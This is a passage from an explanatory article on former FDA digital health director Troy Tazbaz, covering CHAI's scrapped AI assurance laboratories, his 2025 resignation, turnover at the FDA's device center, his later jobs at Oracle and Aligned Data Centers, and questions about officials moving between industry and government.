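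The plan collapsed in early 2025, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reported a year later. Anderson now calls the plan a misstep. He said CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would most want products tested before a hospital bought them, but they wanted monitoring once the products were in use. So Tazbaz was right that monitoring was important, but the laboratories he helped propose were a poor way to provide it.

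A smaller service opened in 2025, when the company BeeKeeperAI began testing models for heart failure on data from Mount Sinai's medical school in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. The service could show how a model performed on nationally representative data, but it couldn't validate it for a particular hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*.

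In October 2025, two Trump administration officials, HHS deputy secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary, attacked CHAI in the Washington Examiner. They wrote in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its large corporate backers the power to regulate start-ups. They called this "regulatory outsourcing" and objected that Biden appointees had sat on CHAI's board while HHS was planning outside audits of AI developers. They also said HHS would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories.

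Anderson replied in a letter to members that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role". The organization maintains that its work is voluntary and meant to inform federal rules, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

CHAI is right about the law, since it never had the power to approve or ban a product. The two federal officials on its board couldn't vote and had left more than a year before the article appeared. But O'Neill and Makary had a point about influence. The two officials had proposed the laboratories with CHAI's leaders and then joined its board. In January 2025, HHS cited their proposal in its strategic plan for AI and said it might consider new rules to encourage testing by public-private partnerships. A voluntary test could have become hard to refuse if the government favored it or hospitals expected it. Gizmodo reported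 that O'Neill told Politico nobody should feel compelled to submit their work "for the analysis of their competitors". He later said that companies could talk to the agencies directly without paying dues to anyone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O'Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*.

Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the article, though Anderson said no hospitals or other care providers did. Other organizations have taken up parts of the original idea. The American Heart Association, for instance, has been working on a laboratory to validate AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions.

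CHAI has moved on to other projects, including one meant to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, July 2026). While federal regulation stalls, some states are setting up sandboxes, where companies can test health AI under supervision. Anderson still thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work (Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026).

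## Why did he leave the FDA, and what has he done since?

Tazbaz left the FDA on 31 January 2025 and gave no reason in his farewell message. He returned to Oracle the next month to plan data centers. By April 2026 he was chief strategy officer of Aligned Data Centers, which develops data centers for other companies.

### The resignation

He announced his departure on LinkedIn, writing, "Today marks my 2 year anniversary at the FDA, and my last day," according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA digital director Troy Tazbaz departs the agency*. The FDA says he started on 30 January 2023, so the anniversary was the day before his post.

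He spent most of the post thanking the agency's leaders for taking a chance on him and letting him do the job somewhat unconventionally. He also encouraged others to consider public service. Drawing on years in corporate operations, he argued that no single AI product would transform health care and that "process innovation will be as important as product innovation". This is a sensible point, because a program that finds collapsed lungs does little good unless patients are treated sooner as a result.

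The FDA did not respond when MedTech Dive asked about his departure. He may have planned from the start to stay for two years. He began another job within a month, so he had probably arranged it before he left. Citeline's *Digital Health Head, AI Leader Tazbaz Leaves US FDA* called his departure another high-level resignation during the Trump transition, but that doesn't explain why he left.

President Trump had taken office 11 days earlier. He quickly rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for the HHS task force that Tripathi helped lead. A new order called for rolling back measures taken under the old one that were inconsistent with American leadership in AI. These changes had a limited direct effect on Tazbaz's work, because the policy on updating AI-enabled devices rests on an act of Congress, which a president can't rescind.

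The administration was also offering federal employees a deal to resign. RAPS reported his departure in an article that also covered lawyers' warnings that employees who accepted might not get paid leave, but it did not connect him with the offer.

### The center after he left

The mass dismissals began two weeks later, so he can't have been reacting to them. On 14 and 15 February the administration fired at least 200 people from CDRH, according to BioCentury's *First round of cuts torpedos FDA morale, more firings expected* (2025). That was roughly a tenth of CDRH's staff of a little over 2,000.

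Citeline's *Weekend US FDA Layoffs* reported that many of those who lost their jobs worked on AI and digital health. They included AI researchers and specialists with doctorates who helped evaluate imaging devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*. Many federal employees received almost identical letters criticizing their performance, though several said their managers had told them their performance wasn't an issue. At the FDA, fees from device and drug companies paid for the work of some of those dismissed, so firing them would have saved taxpayers little.

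The FDA soon reversed some of the dismissals. An anonymous employee told RAPS that the agency had asked most of the fired device reviewers on their team to return, and thought the same was true across CDRH. This single account is about reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the AI researchers came back.

Tazbaz's colleagues were leaving too. In February, the administration fired Ross Segan, who had come from the device maker Olympus to run the office that evaluates products. Doug Kelly of CDRH, who had helped recruit both Segan and Tazbaz, left in March. Other longtime employees retired early or found new jobs. Rhonda Mecl, a former deputy director of the FDA's device inspectorate, told MedTech Dive that staff were advised to take their computers home every night in case they couldn't get back into the office the next day.

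The Digital Health Center of Excellence then had three more leaders in about a year. Sonja Fulmer, the FDA's contact for the final guidance on change control plans, became acting director when Tazbaz left, according to the law firm Venable. She went to the Mayo Clinic that summer. Jessica Paulsen, who had been at the FDA for 15 years, took over with the title of acting deputy director, and by mid-December she was leaving too (Aguilar, 2025, *Key digital and device leaders depart FDA*). That month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a staff shortage was limiting the FDA's oversight of device recalls.

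In February 2026 the center got a permanent director, Rick Abramson. He is a radiologist and had been chief medical officer of Annalise.ai, which makes AI for medical imaging (Orr, 2026, *Radiologist Abramson Takes The Reins At Digital Health Center of Excellence*). He had also consulted for several months in the FDA commissioner's office. Like Tazbaz, he came from industry, but he had medical training, which Tazbaz lacked. A month before his appointment, the agency had announced a more hands-off approach to digital health, according to Radiology Business' *FDA picks radiologist to fill key AI-related role*.

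Abramson was still leading the center in August 2026, when it published its discussion paper on generative AI. The officials above him kept changing. Makary resigned as commissioner in May, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted his resignation, effective 4 December. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that HHS chose Sara Brenner to replace Diamantas, also as acting commissioner.

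In September HHS also named Jared Seehafer, who has worked on software and medical technology for two decades, the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI. He ranks above the directors of the FDA's centers, including CDRH. *HHS Confirms Four Senior FDA Leaders, Including Agency's First-Ever AI Deputy Commissioner* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026) describes this as a sign that the administration wants one approach to AI across the agency. If so, the digital health center may have less freedom to set policy than it had under Tazbaz.

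### Back to Oracle

Tazbaz rejoined Oracle in February 2025 as senior vice president of corporate strategy and operations, according to The Org. Aligned's profile of him adds "for Global Data Center Planning" to the title and says he worked directly with the chief financial officer on expanding Oracle's data centers worldwide. He had done similar planning in his early years at Oracle, but in a more junior post and when the company was spending far less.

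Ten days before he left the FDA, Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate, a joint venture to build data centers for AI. Oracle's spending rose quickly, and by April 2026 it was committing $50 billion to capital investment in a single fiscal year while laying off up to 30,000 employees, according to The Next Web's *Oracle appoints Hilary Maxson as CFO*. Oracle had an obvious use for an experienced planner while it was expanding at this rate, but neither The Org nor Aligned mentions Stargate in describing his job, so it is unclear whether he worked on it.

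It is also unclear whether the job was related to health care. The descriptions of his work cover only data centers and corporate operations, but Oracle still owned the hospital records business it had bought with Cerner, and that business needs data centers like any other cloud service.

### Aligned Data Centers

He stayed at Oracle for no more than about 14 months. An index of Aligned Data Centers' website shows that the company published his profile on 8 April 2026. It gives no start date, but he probably joined after September 2025, when the company published most of the other executives' profiles. The index lists no press release about his appointment, although Aligned issued them for its chief financial officer in 2024 and its head of facility operations in 2025. Aligned's *The Leaders Behind Aligned* still listed him as chief strategy officer in November 2026.

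His job covers long-term growth, the development of campuses for AI, and energy strategy, and he is also supposed to keep the company's commercial, operational and corporate sides working together. Energy strategy matters because a utility may take years to supply power to a big new data center. In October 2025, Aligned announced a plan to shorten the wait at one site by installing batteries. Batteries can carry a site through the hours when demand on the grid is highest, so the utility may be able to connect it sooner. The company had also just broken ground on a 540-megawatt campus in northwest Texas when his profile appeared. Both projects began too early for him to deserve much credit.

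Aligned's website has a testimonial from Oracle's cloud division, which suggests that Oracle is or has been a customer. If so, Tazbaz moved from Oracle, which leases data centers, to one of its suppliers. He already knew the supplier side of the business from his time at Equinix.

Aligned had two facilities and 85 megawatts of capacity in 2018, when the investment firm Macquarie Asset Management (2026) became its owner. By July 2026 it had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, about 75 times as much. But the later figure includes planned capacity that Aligned has not yet built, so built capacity has grown by less.

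Macquarie and its co-investors completed the sale of Aligned on 21 July 2026. The buyers were MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor; BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners; and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a fund whose backers include Nvidia and Microsoft. The deal gave the company an enterprise value of about $40 billion, which includes debt, so the sellers would have received less. Dina (2026) called it the largest data center acquisition on record in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*.

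The buyers promised another $5 billion for expansion and kept the existing management, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026). They agreed to the purchase in October 2025, about six months before Aligned published Tazbaz's profile, so he probably had no part in negotiating it. But his job includes the expansion the money is meant to pay for.

He has kept a low public profile at Aligned. The company's website has videos and a podcast with its finance and technology chiefs, but no title in the index includes his name. He still has a link to medicine through the Science Advancement Council of Meharry Medical College, and he sits on the board of San Diego State University's business school.

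### Moving between industry and the FDA

Several other senior health officials have moved between government and technology companies. Patel went to Google. Amy Abernethy came from Flatiron Health, a cancer data company, and was the FDA's principal deputy commissioner from 2019 to 2021. She then joined Verily, a health company with the same parent as Google. Califf worked for Verily and Google Health between his two terms as commissioner. Oracle had also hired Seema Verma, who ran the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency in Trump's first term, to lead its clinical trials business.

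The FDA hired Tazbaz for his knowledge of industry, which it can't easily teach its own staff. Executives like him usually earn much more in industry, and fewer of them would spend two years in government if they could never go back. When they do return, companies may also better understand what regulators need, which can improve their applications and speed up reviews.

On the other hand, an official who expects to return to industry has a reason not to upset future employers. A company that hires a former official also gets knowledge that its competitors may lack. Healthcare Dive noted that Verma's government work on sharing medical records could be valuable to Oracle as it integrated Cerner.

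The risk is greatest when an official joins a company his own office regulated. In 2025, Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, hired David McMullen, who had spent three years leading the FDA office responsible for regulating it. The hire doesn't prove that he favored the company, but it is easy to see why people would ask whether he did.

Tazbaz's case is less troubling, and none of the reports on his departure or his later jobs documents a conflict of interest. His center did not decide which products could go on sale, and Aligned doesn't need the FDA's permission to build data centers. His move straight back to Oracle is more of a concern, because Oracle sells software to hospitals and computing power to companies that develop AI, and so had some interest in how strictly the FDA regulated medical AI. But that interest was fairly indirect, and his known duties after returning had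 nothing to do with medical devices.

No conflict has been documented, but that is less reassuring than it would be if he had reviewed individual products. Federal law bars former officials from representing a company before the government on specific cases they handled, such as one firm's application. Guidance for a whole industry usually falls outside that rule. Outsiders would also be unlikely to notice if the prospect of another job led an official to draft more lenient guidance. Public comment and the number of people involved in drafting offer some protection, because they make it hard for one director to skew a document alone.

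Short stays also have a practical drawback. Tazbaz left 25 days after the FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, before most companies had sent in their comments. Fulmer and Paulsen took over responding to them, and both left before the agency had finished.
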